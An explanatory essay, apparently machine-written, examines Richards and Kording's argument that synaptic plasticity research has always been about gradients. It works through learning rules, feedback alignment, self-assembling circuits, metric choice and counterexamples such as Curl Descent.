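# Blake Richards and Konrad Kording on synaptic plasticity as gradient-following

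## What the essay argues

Synaptic plasticity is lasting change in the strength of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A synapse's strength is the size of the sending neuron's effect on the receiving one. Neuroscientists have long suspected that animals learn largely through these changes, but it is hard to explain how many small changes scattered across the brain make an animal better at anything. A precise link between plasticity and useful behaviour is still missing, as Bredenberg and Savin wrote in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023).

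Blake Richards and Konrad Kording's essay on this problem, "The study of plasticity has always been about gradients", appeared in The Journal of Physiology in 2023 (volume 601, issue 15, pages 3141–3149). Richards works on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team and is an associate professor at McGill University, according to Mila's profile *Blake Richards*. Kording is a professor of bioengineering and neuroscience at the University of Pennsylvania and co-directs a Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Konrad Kording*.

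Richards and Kording's thesis uses several terms from machine learning. An objective is a number that scores performance. For an animal learning to reach for a target, it might be the average distance by which the animal misses. An objective like this one, for which lower is better, is called a loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each synapse, and each slope measures how much the objective changes when that synapse changes slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing every synapse in proportion to the negative of its slope. A learning rule is a formula for how each synapse changes, given the signals available to it.

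The last term is credit assignment, which means working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, to improve performance. Suppose the animal reaches too far to the left. Of the enormous number of synapses involved in the movement, a few pushed the arm left, others pushed it right, and most had no effect that mattered. Each synapse can respond only to the chemical and electrical signals it receives, yet the success of the movement depends on neurons all over the brain. Bredenberg and Savin call this problem "a great mystery", and the essay is about it.

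### The argument in the abstract

Richards and Kording begin the essay's abstract by asking how physiological changes can improve performance. They think this question has always driven experiments on plasticity, even when nobody stated it.

Richards and Kording give two examples. The first is Hebbian plasticity, in which synapses change depending on the joint activity of the sending and receiving neurons. Only synapses whose sending neuron was active change, which avoids useless changes. If the sending neuron was silent, its synapse had no effect on what the receiving neuron just did, so a slightly stronger or weaker synapse would have made no difference.

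The other example involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release and that can switch on plasticity in the neurons it reaches. The change depends on whether a reward arrives, and it stops when everything is predictable. A plausible reason is that an animal learns nothing new about how to do better when it gets exactly the reward it expected.

Both examples rely on an intuitive sense of which changes are useful. Richards and Kording say that machine learning makes this exact by showing that performance improves when the changes correlate with the gradient of an objective. They add that this holds for any system that improves through small changes, whatever it is made of. Brains presumably improve that way, so physiologists who looked for useful forms of plasticity were implicitly looking for ways the brain could approximate a gradient. Richards and Kording conclude that gradients are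 "a unifying idea to explain the many facets of neuronal plasticity".

### Why improvement requires correlation with the gradient

The step about correlation carries most of the weight, and it takes only a line of calculus. Call the list of synaptic strengths w, the loss L, its gradient ∇L and a small change in the strengths Δw. Then the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ ∇L · Δw

where the dot means: multiply each synapse's slope by that synapse's change, and add up the results. Bredenberg and Savin derive their own test for learning rules this way. The loss falls only if the sum is negative.

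In a system with two synapses and a gradient of (4, 3), strengthening the first synapse by a tiny amount raises the loss by four times that amount, and strengthening the second raises it by three times. We can compare four possible changes, each with a total length of 0.01.

| Change | First synapse | Second synapse | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.05 |
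| First synapse only | −0.01 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Second synapse goes the wrong way | −0.008 | +0.006 | −0.014 |
| Step along (−3, 4) | −0.006 | +0.008 | 0 |

Steepest descent necessarily reduces the loss most. A rule that ignores the second synapse achieves 80% of that reduction, and even a rule that moves the second synapse in the wrong direction reduces the loss. The step along (−3, 4) is at right angles to the gradient, so it changes both synapses but leaves the loss unchanged to first order. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024), which cites the essay, makes the same point in general terms, stating that no learning occurs when the update is at right angles to the gradient.

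"Correlate" therefore means only that the change makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the downhill direction. Half of all directions meet this weak requirement, so a random small change has about an even chance of helping.

A random change to the synapses that lowers the loss usually won't lower it much. With N synapses, the overlap between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√N of the maximum. For a million synapses, a random step that lowers the loss does so by roughly a thousandth as much as a steepest-descent step of the same length. A big network can therefore improve a little without much difficulty, but it needs a good estimate of the gradient to improve quickly.

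### What the derivation assumes

The changes have to be small because the formula treats the loss as a straight slope, while real losses curve. Suppose the loss in the example curves upward along the steepest direction, so that a step of length s changes it by −5s + 50s². A step of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.045, close to the 0.05 that the formula predicts. A step of 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, and a step of 0.2 raises it by 1, even though the step points straight downhill. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* contains a formula for the best size of a plastic change, and upward curvature limits that size for the same reason.

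The objective also has to be smooth for its slopes to be defined. This is a worry for neurons, which mostly communicate through all-or-nothing spikes, but it probably doesn't defeat the argument. Shoji and colleagues note that similar results hold for losses with corners, given a suitable substitute for the gradient.

More troublesome, to my mind's eye of any sceptical physiologist, is that somebody has to choose the objective.

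[Correction: the sentence above should read "More troublesome is that somebody has to choose the objective."]

A change in synaptic strengths is not enough to identify the objective it serves. Weakening only the first synapse by 0.01 lowers the loss with gradient (4, 3), but it also lowers a different loss with gradient (1, −10), and every other loss whose first slope is positive. Bredenberg and Savin conclude that any update that reduces one objective reduces infinitely many others, and that committing to one of them reflects the theorist's preferences. At the extreme, a theorist could declare that the brain's objective is to behave exactly as it does. Every change would then count as an improvement, and the theory would explain nothing.

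The derivation does not require backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in artificial neural networks, which passes error signals backwards through the layers. Many people who doubt that the brain follows gradients are doubting that it runs backpropagation. But a system could change one synapse slightly, check whether performance improved, and keep or reverse the change. This is very slow, but it still follows the gradient. The adjustable quantities also do not have to be synaptic strengths. Shoji and colleagues cite the essay when they list receptor densities among the biological variables that learning might adjust.

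### Three claims in one title

The essay's argument combines three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. Mathematical: small changes improve performance only if they correlate with the gradient.
2. Biological: the brain has mechanisms that estimate gradients.
3. Historical: the study of plasticity is best read as a search for those mechanisms.

The mathematical claim is true given its assumptions, but it doesn't establish the biological claim. A system can improve by luck, or because evolution built in a fixed change that happens to help, without anything in it that tracks the gradient. To support the biological claim, an experimenter would want to see that when a change in the task changes the gradient, synaptic changes follow the new gradient.

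Richards and Kording had both defended versions of the biological claim before. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain optimises cost functions (their term for losses), that these differ between brain areas and over development, and that the optimisation takes place within specialised, pre-built structures. They saw that the first proposal could be empty, since even the laws of physics can be described as minimising something. They therefore made the stronger claim that the brain has powerful mechanisms for credit assignment across many layers of neurons, and ways of specifying which cost functions it optimises. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Richards, Kording and a large group of co-authors urged neuroscientists to describe brain circuits by their objectives, learning rules and architectures.

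Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021), in *How learning unfolds in the brain*, call this general view the "optimization framework". They cite both papers for it and point out that researchers on birdsong, movement and reward learning had long held similar ideas. They also think some features of learning in the brain do not fit the framework easily, such as changes in neural activity that have nothing to do with the task.

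By the time of the essay, the biological claim had respectable support among theorists. In *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), a panel agreed that good credit assignment probably requires plasticity to at least roughly approximate gradient descent on some objective, though they regarded the nature of that objective as largely unknown. The claim about plasticity is an inference from how well animals learn, not an observation of synapses following a gradient. According to *Curl Descent* (2025), direct evidence of gradient-based learning in biological circuits is still lacking.

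Richards and Kording's argument does not require the brain to follow the gradient exactly. *How Gradient Estimator Variance and Bias Impact Learning in Neural Networks* (2023), which they wrote with Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, starts from the premise that real brains cannot do so. Any estimate of the gradient will have some variance (random scatter around the true gradient) and some bias (a consistent error in one direction). They found that both can impair learning on the training data, but that a certain amount can help a network generalise to new data. This makes the claim that synaptic plasticity follows gradients more believable, but also harder to refute, because a poor match between plasticity and the gradient might just be a noisy estimate.

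The "always" in the title makes the historical claim a strong one, because many researchers have studied how synapses change without asking what the change is good for. Bredenberg and Savin distinguish phenomenological models, which summarise data, and mechanistic models, which trace physical causes, from normative models, which explain why a form of plasticity is useful. Their example of phenomenological work is the study of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, where the change in a synapse depends on whether the sending neuron fires just before or just after the receiving one. Many early researchers fitted exponential curves to the measured changes, which one can do well without any view about performance.

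Richards and Kording can reply that they wrote "implicitly". Physiologists chose to study activity, timing and reward, rather than other things that might alter a synapse, because they hoped to explain learning, and learning means getting better at something. Read that way, the historical claim is a reasonable interpretation of what the field was for, though a much less convincing description of what individual experimenters were trying to find out.

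## How known forms of plasticity can estimate a gradient

A synapse can't detect how well the animal is doing, so it isn't obvious how it could change in line with its own slope. Theorists have found several rules that achieve this, at least roughly, using signals that neurons might plausibly have. The derivations below come from that wider technical literature, not from Richards and Kording's essay.

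### One neuron with a teacher

Take a neuron whose output is the sum of its inputs xᵢ, each multiplied by the strength wᵢ of its synapse. Suppose a teacher supplies a target, and let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½(output − target)². The slope for each synapse is then

∂L/∂wᵢ = (output − target) · xᵢ

Gradient descent changes each synapse by η · (target − output) · xᵢ, where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

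Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 2, and the strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The output is 1.5. If the target is 1, the slopes are 0.5, 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, gradient descent weakens the first synapse by 0.05 and the third by 0.1. The output falls to 1.25, which halves the error. The second synapse doesn't change, because its input was 0.

A purely Hebbian rule uses the output where gradient descent uses the error, so the change is η · output · xᵢ. Like gradient descent, it leaves the silent synapse unchanged and changes the third synapse twice as much as the first, but it strengthens both where gradient descent would weaken them. The output rises to 2.25, and the error grows from 0.5 to 1.25. If the target had been 3, the same changes would have reduced the error. The rule doesn't depend on the target, so whether the neuron gets better at the task is a matter of luck.

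Hebbian rules can still follow the gradient of some other objective. The one above climbs the gradient of ½ output², which grows without limit as the neuron becomes more active. Bredenberg and Savin mention a related rule that Oja published in 1982. It avoids this unlimited growth and finds the directions in which the inputs vary most. They consider finding these directions much too simple an objective to account for sensory processing.

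### Learning from reward alone

Animals rarely have a teacher who supplies the right output for each neuron. More often they get a reward, a single number that doesn't show which neurons contributed to it. A neuron can still estimate its slope by trial and error if its activity varies a little at random.

Let ξᵢ be the random variation in neuron i's activity, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Let R be the reward and R̄ the reward that the animal expected. The rule is

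Δwᵢⱼ = η · (R − R̄) · ξᵢ · xⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the synapse from input j to neuron i. If the neuron was more active than usual and the reward was better than expected, its active inputs get stronger. If it was more active and the reward was disappointing, they get weaker. This is a three-factor rule, meaning one that multiplies sending activity, receiving activity and a further signal such as reward.

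To find the average change, write gₖ for the slope of the reward with respect to neuron k's activity. For small variations, R ≈ R₀ + Σₖ gₖξₖ, where R₀ is the reward without any variation. Now multiply R − R̄ by ξᵢ and take the average. R₀ and R̄ drop out, because ξᵢ averages zero. If different neurons vary independently, the products ξₖξᵢ also average zero, except when k = i. That leaves

average Δwᵢⱼ = η σ² gᵢ xⱼ

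and gᵢxⱼ is the slope of the reward with respect to this synapse. On average, then, the rule climbs the gradient of the reward, even though no neuron has calculated it.

Subtracting the expected reward removes most of the noise. For example, let ξ be +1 or −1 with equal chance, let the reward R be 5 + 0.2ξ, and let the input x be 1. The expected reward R̄ is then 5, and the product (R − R̄) · ξ · x is 0.2 on every trial. Without subtracting R̄, the product is 5.2 on half the trials and −4.8 on the others. The average is still 0.2, but it would take many trials to notice.

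If the reward doesn't depend on a neuron's variation, gᵢ is zero, so the synapse doesn't change on average, though individual trials may still strengthen or weaken it. If the animal also predicts the reward perfectly, R − R̄ is zero on every trial, so the synapse doesn't change. Richards and Kording's dopamine example follows this pattern.

*Tutorial 1*, a lesson by Richards, Pogodin and colleagues for the online school Neuromatch Academy, derives a closely related rule called node perturbation. The network processes the same input with and without the noise, and the difference in loss replaces R − R̄. An animal usually can't repeat a moment this way, so it would need a running estimate of the expected reward.

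The mechanisms needed to estimate a gradient from reward are reasonably realistic. Bredenberg and Savin cite growing evidence that chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine carry information about reward widely through the brain and affect plasticity where they arrive. Rewards often come late, but a synapse could keep a temporary chemical record of its recent activity, called an "eligibility trace", until the reward signal reaches it.

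### Why the estimates get worse in large networks

The rule above is unbiased for small variations: its average update points along the gradient. But it can easily become biased. Suppose the neuron can't separate its random variation from its ordinary activity, so the rule uses total activity in place of ξ. This causes no bias if the expected reward is exactly right. But if, in the example, the neuron's ordinary activity is 10 and the animal expects a reward of 5.1 when the true average is 5, the average of the product is −0.8 instead of 0.2. The synapse then weakens when it should strengthen, and running more trials doesn't correct the error.

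Variance is the bigger problem. The reward depends on what every neuron did, so random variation in the other neurons adds noise to any one synapse's estimate of the gradient. Richards and colleagues calculate that, for a single layer, the variance of this estimate grows with the number of neurons under node perturbation, and with the number of neurons times the number of inputs under weight perturbation, which adds noise to every synapse separately.

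Their formulas imply that in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 equally important neurons, node perturbation needs about 1,000 trials, and weight perturbation about a million, before the scatter in a synapse's estimate is as small as the slope itself. The brain has vastly more than a million synapses. Bredenberg and Savin describe the same problem with REINFORCE, a reward-based algorithm from 1992, whose performance falls quickly as the network grows or the reward comes later.

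This problem may be less serious than it once seemed. In *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) report that recent methods of this general kind can compete with backpropagation in artificial networks, and they suggest that the brain uses its own noise to learn this way. They agree that such methods generally need more samples, especially with many parameters. Animals often learn from few trials, so it's hard to see how reward and random variation could account for all learning in a large brain.

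### Sending errors backwards

Backpropagation avoids most of this noise by calculating each neuron's share of the error. Consider a neuron in the middle of a network, with a connection of strength 2 to one output neuron and −1 to another. If the outputs are too high by 0.5 and 0.3, the slope of the loss with respect to the middle neuron's activity is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. (For squared error and linear outputs, this is exact.)

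The errors arise at the outputs, but the middle neuron must receive them weighted by the strengths of its own outgoing connections. A separate set of feedback connections could carry them, but those connections would also need strengths of 2 and −1, and would have to change whenever the forward connections did. Nobody knows of a mechanism that copies strengths from one set of synapses to another in this way, a difficulty called the weight transport problem.

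Huh (2026) points out in *The Self-Assembling Brain* that backpropagation also requires the feedback pathway to use the exact sensitivity of every forward neuron to its input. Matching connections in both directions conflict with Dale's law, the observation that a neuron generally either excites the neurons it contacts or inhibits them. If an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron contact each other, their connections have opposite signs and can't match.

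In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues published feedback alignment, a simple way to avoid the copying problem. They gave the feedback connections random strengths and never changed them. In the example, feedback strengths of 1 and 0.4 would give a signal of 0.62, which has the right sign, but strengths of −1 and 0.4 would give −0.38, and the middle neuron would change in the wrong direction.

Learning works anyway because the forward connections come to resemble the feedback connections. When an output is too low, the feedback makes middle neurons with positive feedback connections more active. The output neuron's synapses follow the single-neuron rule, so they strengthen most where the middle neuron is most active. Middle neurons with positive feedback connections therefore tend to develop positive forward connections, and the random feedback becomes usable for estimating the gradient.

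Feedback alignment can be only slightly less accurate than backpropagation. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, compared the two on seven sets of images. Feedback alignment did worse on all seven, by between 0.2 and 3.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it scored 47.9% against 50.4% for backpropagation. Both scores are poor by the standards of machine learning. The test used small, simple networks, so it provides little evidence about hard problems.

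### What a good theory would need

It is fairly easy to invent a rule that solves one problem and ignores the rest. Bredenberg and Savin therefore propose a list of criteria for theories of why plasticity is useful:

- The rule improves performance on some objective, which for small changes means that it correlates with the gradient.
- It is local: it uses only signals that could be available at the synapse.
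- It doesn't rely on wiring that anatomists have shown not to exist, and it can accommodate spikes, several layers, and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons.
- It can link an action to consequences that come later.
- It can learn while the animal is acting, if that is when the animal learns.
- It keeps working as the network and the task grow.
- It makes specific predictions that experiments can test.

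They warn against using simulations alone to judge whether a rule meets the performance criterion, since a rule that works in one network may fail in another or on a different task. They call locality "a slippery concept" because nobody has a complete list of the signals available to a synapse. They also say that meeting every criterion at once has proved extremely difficult with existing models.

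REINFORCE does well on most of the list, at least for tasks with explicit rewards, but it scales poorly. Feedback alignment avoids much of REINFORCE's noise but needs more elaborate wiring. In its standard form, each forward neuron has its own partner in the feedback pathway, and how a developing brain would match them up still needs to be explained.

### Circuits that assemble themselves

Liao and colleagues address the circuit's wiring. They first released their paper in 2024, and PNAS published it on 9 October 2026, according to Michalowski's *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (2026). They argue that earlier models explain how a given circuit learns but take the circuit itself for granted.

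Their model has an ascending stream of neurons, which processes the input, and a descending stream, which carries the error. Connections within a stream make neurons fire, while those between the streams only deliver teaching signals. All the connections start out random, and the two streams don't need the same number of neurons. Each synapse changes by the product of a sending-side signal and a receiving-side signal, minus a small decay. For many of these synapses, the receiving-side signal arrives through other synapses on the same neuron, which makes the rule "heterosynaptic".

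They prove that the connections running from one stream to the other come to match those running back. If the learning rates are equal, the two connections in each pair grow by the same product and decay at the same rate, so any initial difference between them shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if the forward and feedback pathways match closely as well, each forward layer changes by the gradient-descent step multiplied by a matrix, plus the decay. The matrix can change the step's direction, but not so much that the step points towards higher loss.

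Nobody has proved that the two pathways will match. The pathways usually moved closer together in successful runs, but Liao and colleagues show a run with four hidden layers in which training broke down as the mismatch grew. They say that adjusting the learning rates can often prevent this. Huh explains that depth is a worry because small errors compound as the feedback passes back through the layers.

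The self-assembling circuit beat backpropagation on six of the seven sets of images, by at most about 1.6 points. Liao and colleagues chose the best of 64 combinations of learning rates for the circuit, so these small wins don't mean much.

A companion theory from the same group gives a more general reason to expect gradients from rules that multiply two signals. Let vᵢⱼ be the strength of a connection between feedback neuron j, with activity bⱼ, and forward neuron i, with activity pᵢ. Suppose it changes by pᵢbⱼ − γvᵢⱼ, where γ is the rate of decay. Once it settles, γvᵢⱼ = pᵢbⱼ. Let gᵢ now stand for the slope of the loss with respect to pᵢ. Multiplying both sides by gᵢ and adding up over the forward neurons gives

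bⱼ = γ · (Σᵢ gᵢvᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ gᵢpᵢ)

So the feedback neurons' activity is proportional to the gradient, as filtered through the connections. The denominator is a single number, and its sign determines whether the forward neurons move down the loss or up it. The whole network learns only if this sign is right for every group of neurons. In networks of ReLU neurons, which are silent below a threshold and respond linearly above it, the number is the same for every layer, so the layers either all move down the loss or all move up it.

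The result is weaker than it looks because, once the connections have settled for one particular input, the teaching signal to each forward neuron is a multiple of that neuron's own activity. The signal raises the activity of the whole group together, much as a Hebbian rule would, which helps only when more activity lowers the loss. With many different inputs, the connections never settle exactly, so the argument relies on simulations.

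In one of these experiments, the theorists trained 100 randomly wired circuits on CIFAR-10. Each possible connection between neighbouring layers, or between the two streams, had a 70% chance of existing. The circuits used a type of neuron that doesn't guarantee agreement on the sign. Alignment between the synaptic changes and the true gradient started at zero and rose during training in all 100 circuits. The theorists describe the level it reached only as close to order one, where 1 would normally mean perfect alignment. Wiring mattered more in another experiment, where neurons could output only one of two values. Accuracy there ranged from 10%, which is chance, to about 40%, depending on which layers the theorists connected.

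Liao and colleagues also let circuits evolve, adding and removing connections at random and keeping the circuits that learned best. They report that the synaptic changes became increasingly aligned with the gradient over the generations, although they selected only for performance. This is unsurprising given the link between improvement and the gradient.

All of this makes it more believable that a brain could estimate gradients, but it isn't evidence that any brain does. Liao told Michalowski that current AI doesn't necessarily learn by the brain's algorithm. The self-assembling circuit may not either, since it finishes processing a still input before it sends any errors back, while the cortex has to process a continuous stream. Huh adds that nobody has yet directly shown how the cortex could implement connections that deliver teaching signals without also helping to make neurons fire.

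The theory can at least be tested. Liao and colleagues predict that all four kinds of connection, within and between the streams, are plastic, whereas feedback alignment requires the feedback connections to stay fixed. They cite evidence that synapses in adult mice change, especially during learning, in the layer of cortex where much of the feedback arrives. They also cite recent recordings of teaching signals in mice. The synaptic changes are evidence against fixed feedback in that part of the brain, but many learning rules besides theirs would also allow them.

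## Objections from theory

A limited search found no formal commentary on Richards and Kording's essay. The closest things to replies are research papers, mostly by theorists, and only some cite the essay.

### Is the claim true by definition?

If every rule that improves performance counts as following a gradient, then finding that the brain follows one is not a discovery. Shoji and colleagues prove something close to that premise.

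Shoji and colleagues prove that a wide class of learning rules that lower a loss are natural gradient descent under some metric. A metric is a way of measuring the distance between two sets of synaptic strengths. Steepest descent means lowering the loss as much as possible for a given distance moved, so changing the metric can change which direction is steepest. Natural gradient descent, in the broad sense used here, is steepest descent under whatever metric is chosen, even an unusual one.

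Let y be the downhill direction, −∇L, and let g be the change that the rule makes. A metric is a symmetric matrix M that gives every step a positive squared length, and natural gradient descent under M makes the change M⁻¹y. So the task is to find a metric for which Mg = y. If the rule lowers the loss, then y · g is positive, and this works:

M = yyᵀ / (y · g) + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Here yyᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is yᵢyⱼ, and the vectors uᵢ span all the directions at right angles to g. When M multiplies g, the second part gives zero and the first gives y. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric that turns g into y has this form.

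The earlier step changes only the first synapse when the gradient is (4, 3). This step is steepest descent under one metric that gives a step (a, b) the squared length 4a² + 6ab + 8.5b². Under this metric, moving one unit of distance by changing only the first synapse lowers the loss by 2, while moving one unit in the ordinary downhill direction lowers it by only about 1.7.

How contrived is such a metric? One measure is its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which shows how unevenly it stretches different directions. Ordinary distance has a condition number of 1. If ψ is the angle between g and y, the lowest condition number that any suitable metric can have is

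(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

The condition number is 4 for the one-synapse step, where sin ψ is 0.6. It is 49 for the step that moves the second synapse the wrong way, and about 4 million for a typical random downhill step in a network with a million synapses. No suitable metric exists for a step at right angles to the gradient.

The theorem also covers noisy rules and rules that take discrete steps, if the steps are small enough. It even covers rules that temporarily increase the loss. Shoji and colleagues count a rule as effective if the loss is always lower after some fixed time, and then replace the loss with its average over the upcoming period of that length. This average falls steadily, but it depends on the changes the rule will make during that period, so the rule helps define the objective it supposedly follows.

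Shoji and colleagues think their result supports the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. A later version of the paper, *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov), presents the same central result. Richards "communicated" that version, which usually means he handled it as an editor.

A sceptic can instead conclude that the theorem has nothing in particular to do with learning, because it assumes that the loss falls and then builds the metric from the update. Shoji and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians had already proved a version for any continuous system in which some quantity always falls. One example is a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature, where the loss is the squared difference between the two temperatures.

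Shoji and colleagues are right that improvement through small changes always involves a gradient. But the sceptic is right that the existence of M is no evidence that the brain estimates gradients, because one needs to know the gradient to construct M. The condition number doesn't help much either, because it depends only on ψ. It would be more informative to measure whether ψ stays well below 90 degrees in a large network as the task changes.

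### Which distance should the brain use?

Most theories of gradient descent use ordinary Euclidean distance, in which a change of 0.1 counts the same for every synapse. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, argue that theorists usually make this choice without noticing. Their paper predates the essay by three years, but it raises a problem for anyone who says the brain follows "the" gradient.

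Part of the problem is that the size of a gradient step depends on the choice of units. Suppose that learning adjusts a voltage, and that a theorist sets the change equal to 0.01 times the negative slope. If the theorist switches from volts to millivolts, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller. The rule then gives a number a thousandth as large, and that number is in millivolts, so the actual change is a million times smaller even though the neuron is the same. When learning adjusts several quantities in different units, changing one unit also changes the direction of the step.

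Theorists can remove the units by dividing each quantity by its average or maximum, but then they have to choose what to divide by. Even when quantities have no units, gradient descent depends on how the system is described. Surace and colleagues give the example of the loss (x − 1)², starting at x = 2. Gradient descent on x initially lowers x at a rate of 2, while gradient descent on the square root of x initially lowers x at a rate of 16. They compare this to a mountaineer using a distorted map, on which the route that crosses the contour lines at right angles is no longer the steepest route up the mountain.

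A metric on n adjustable quantities has n(n + 1)/2 separate components, each of which can vary from place to place. For a thousand synapses, that is 500,500 components. The claim that the brain descends some loss therefore predicts very little on its own about how individual synapses change, even if everyone agrees on the loss.

Surace and colleagues suggest using biology to narrow the choice of metric. A metric could reflect the energy needed for each change. Raising a synapse's chance of releasing its chemical signal from 0.9 to 1, for example, might take more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Or a metric could treat equal percentage changes as the same size. Statisticians favour the Fisher information metric for probability distributions, but Surace and colleagues see no clear reason why natural selection would favour it too.

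Richards and Kording's basic requirement still holds, because whether a change points downhill doesn't depend on the metric. When a theorist switches from volts to millivolts, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller and the number for a given physical change becomes a thousand times larger, so their product stays the same. But the metric does affect how closely a change follows steepest descent. The one-synapse step is 37 degrees away from steepest descent under ordinary distance and exactly on it under the metric above. A claim that plasticity approximates the gradient well is therefore incomplete without a specified metric.

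Richards himself has worked on this problem, as last author of *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues, 2023). The paper cites the essay for the claim that small updates must, on average, correlate with some gradient. It separates the signal that determines which way a synapse changes from the geometry that determines how much it changes in response.

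Suppose two synapses have strengths of 1 and 10, and both receive a signal of −0.1. Euclidean gradient descent adds the signal to each strength, which gives 0.9 and 9.9. An alternative rule multiplies each strength by e^−0.1, which gives about 0.90 and 9.05. This rule adds the signal to the logarithm of each strength, so the strong synapse changes ten times as much as the weak one.

The sum of many small, roughly independent changes tends towards a bell curve, so the total changes in strength should form a bell curve under the Euclidean rule. Under the multiplicative rule, the changes in the *logarithm* of strength should form one instead. Pogodin and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, and find that the shape doesn't depend on the loss or the training data. Their proof requires the changes to be small compared with the starting strengths, and inputs that are far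 apart to be only weakly correlated.

They also tested the idea on artificial networks with 0.3 to 53.4 million parameters. They used one of three rules to train each network further on new photographs, from roughly 550 for the smallest network to 7,300 for the largest. They then checked which assumed geometry made the changes look most like a bell curve. This method always distinguished the multiplicative rule from the two additive ones, but sometimes gave the wrong additive rule.

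Experimenters have found that synaptic strengths in several brain areas are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. There are many weak synapses and a few very strong ones. Pogodin and colleagues conclude that the brain is unlikely to use Euclidean gradient descent, and they say that one set of electron microscope measurements of synapse size rules it out.

"Rules it out" seems too strong. Pogodin and colleagues' theorem is about changes in synaptic strength, but most of these data are strengths measured at a single time. If the strengths were log-normal before learning, small additive changes could leave them looking roughly log-normal afterwards. Pogodin and colleagues show that two different non-Euclidean rules can fit the microscope data, depending on the starting strengths, and they recommend measuring the same synapses before and after learning. Even those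 measurements would reveal only the geometry, because the bell curve should appear for many kinds of teaching signal, whether or not the signal is a gradient.

### Learning with some synapses going the wrong way

Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic make a more direct challenge in *Curl Descent*. They cite the essay as an example of the "dominant view" that effective learning must follow a gradient. They point out that the same signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another, depending on the type of neuron and synapse, and that no known mechanism coordinates these differences. So they ask what happens if some synapses do the exact opposite of gradient descent.

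In the smallest example from Ninou and colleagues, an input drives a hidden neuron through a synapse of strength w₁, and the hidden neuron drives an output neuron through a synapse of strength w₂. The network multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and the goal is w₁w₂ = 1. The error is e = 1 − w₁w₂, and the loss is ½e². Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂e and w₂ at the rate w₁e. Ninou and colleagues reverse the sign of the second rate, so w₂ changes at the rate −w₁e.

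By the product rule, w₁w₂ now changes at the rate (w₂² − w₁²)e, which means that

rate of change of e = (w₁² − w₂²) · e

A small error shrinks if w₁² − w₂² is negative and grows if it is positive. The weights (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both solve the task perfectly, but the value is −3.75 at the first and +3.75 at the second, so the network corrects small errors at the first, while even the slightest error drives it away from the second. Under ordinary gradient descent, the corresponding value is −4.25 at both, so small errors shrink at either solution.

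What happens after that is odd. The flipped rule keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so the strengths move around a circle. Starting from (2, 0.4), where the loss is only 0.02, they move away from the nearby solution, the loss climbs to about 4.7, and then they settle at another solution near (−0.5, −2). But if w₁² + w₂² starts below 2, the circle never reaches a solution, and the strengths go round forever. (*Curl Descent* gives this threshold as 1 rather than 2, but no pair of numbers whose product is 1 has squares that add up to less than 2.)

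In larger networks, the result depends on which synapses have flipped rules. Ninou and colleagues studied linear networks with one hidden layer and one output. When they flipped synapses from the inputs to the hidden layer, the solutions stayed stable only if the hidden neurons outnumbered the inputs by roughly three to one or more. Otherwise the synaptic strengths changed chaotically and the network performed badly. When they flipped synapses from the hidden layer to the output, the solutions could remain stable with up to half of those synapses flipped. Even when the solutions became unstable, the network often found another good one after a spike in the loss.

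Flipping a synapse can also speed up learning. Ninou and colleagues found this when they flipped the rule for a single output synapse in a nonlinear network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 1,010 adjustable strengths. The advantage grew with more training data and shrank as they flipped more output synapses, but it remained when half were flipped. It disappeared on harder tasks, where both rules did poorly. They suggest that the flipped synapse helps the network escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still go lower.

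This surprising result is less damaging to Richards and Kording than it sounds. With some synapses reversed, learning still lowers the loss as long as those synapses account for less than half of the sum of the squared slopes. A network with one reversed synapse out of 1,010 will usually move in nearly the same direction as gradient descent. In the two-synapse network, the error shrinks exactly when w₁² is less than w₂².

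It helps to separate two things that "following a gradient" could mean. A rule can lower a loss without being the gradient of any function. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²), and the strengths change at these rates:

- w₁ changes at −w₁ + 0.75w₂
- w₂ changes at −w₂ − 0.75w₁

The loss falls at the rate w₁² + w₂², so the strengths spiral in to the minimum. But the rates at which the strengths change are not the gradient of any smooth function. If they were, the effect of w₂ on the first rate would equal the effect of w₁ on the second, because both would be the same second derivative, but here the effects are 0.75 and −0.75. The rotation in this motion is the "curl" in the paper's title. Feedback alignment still learns even though its motion generally has a rotational part too.

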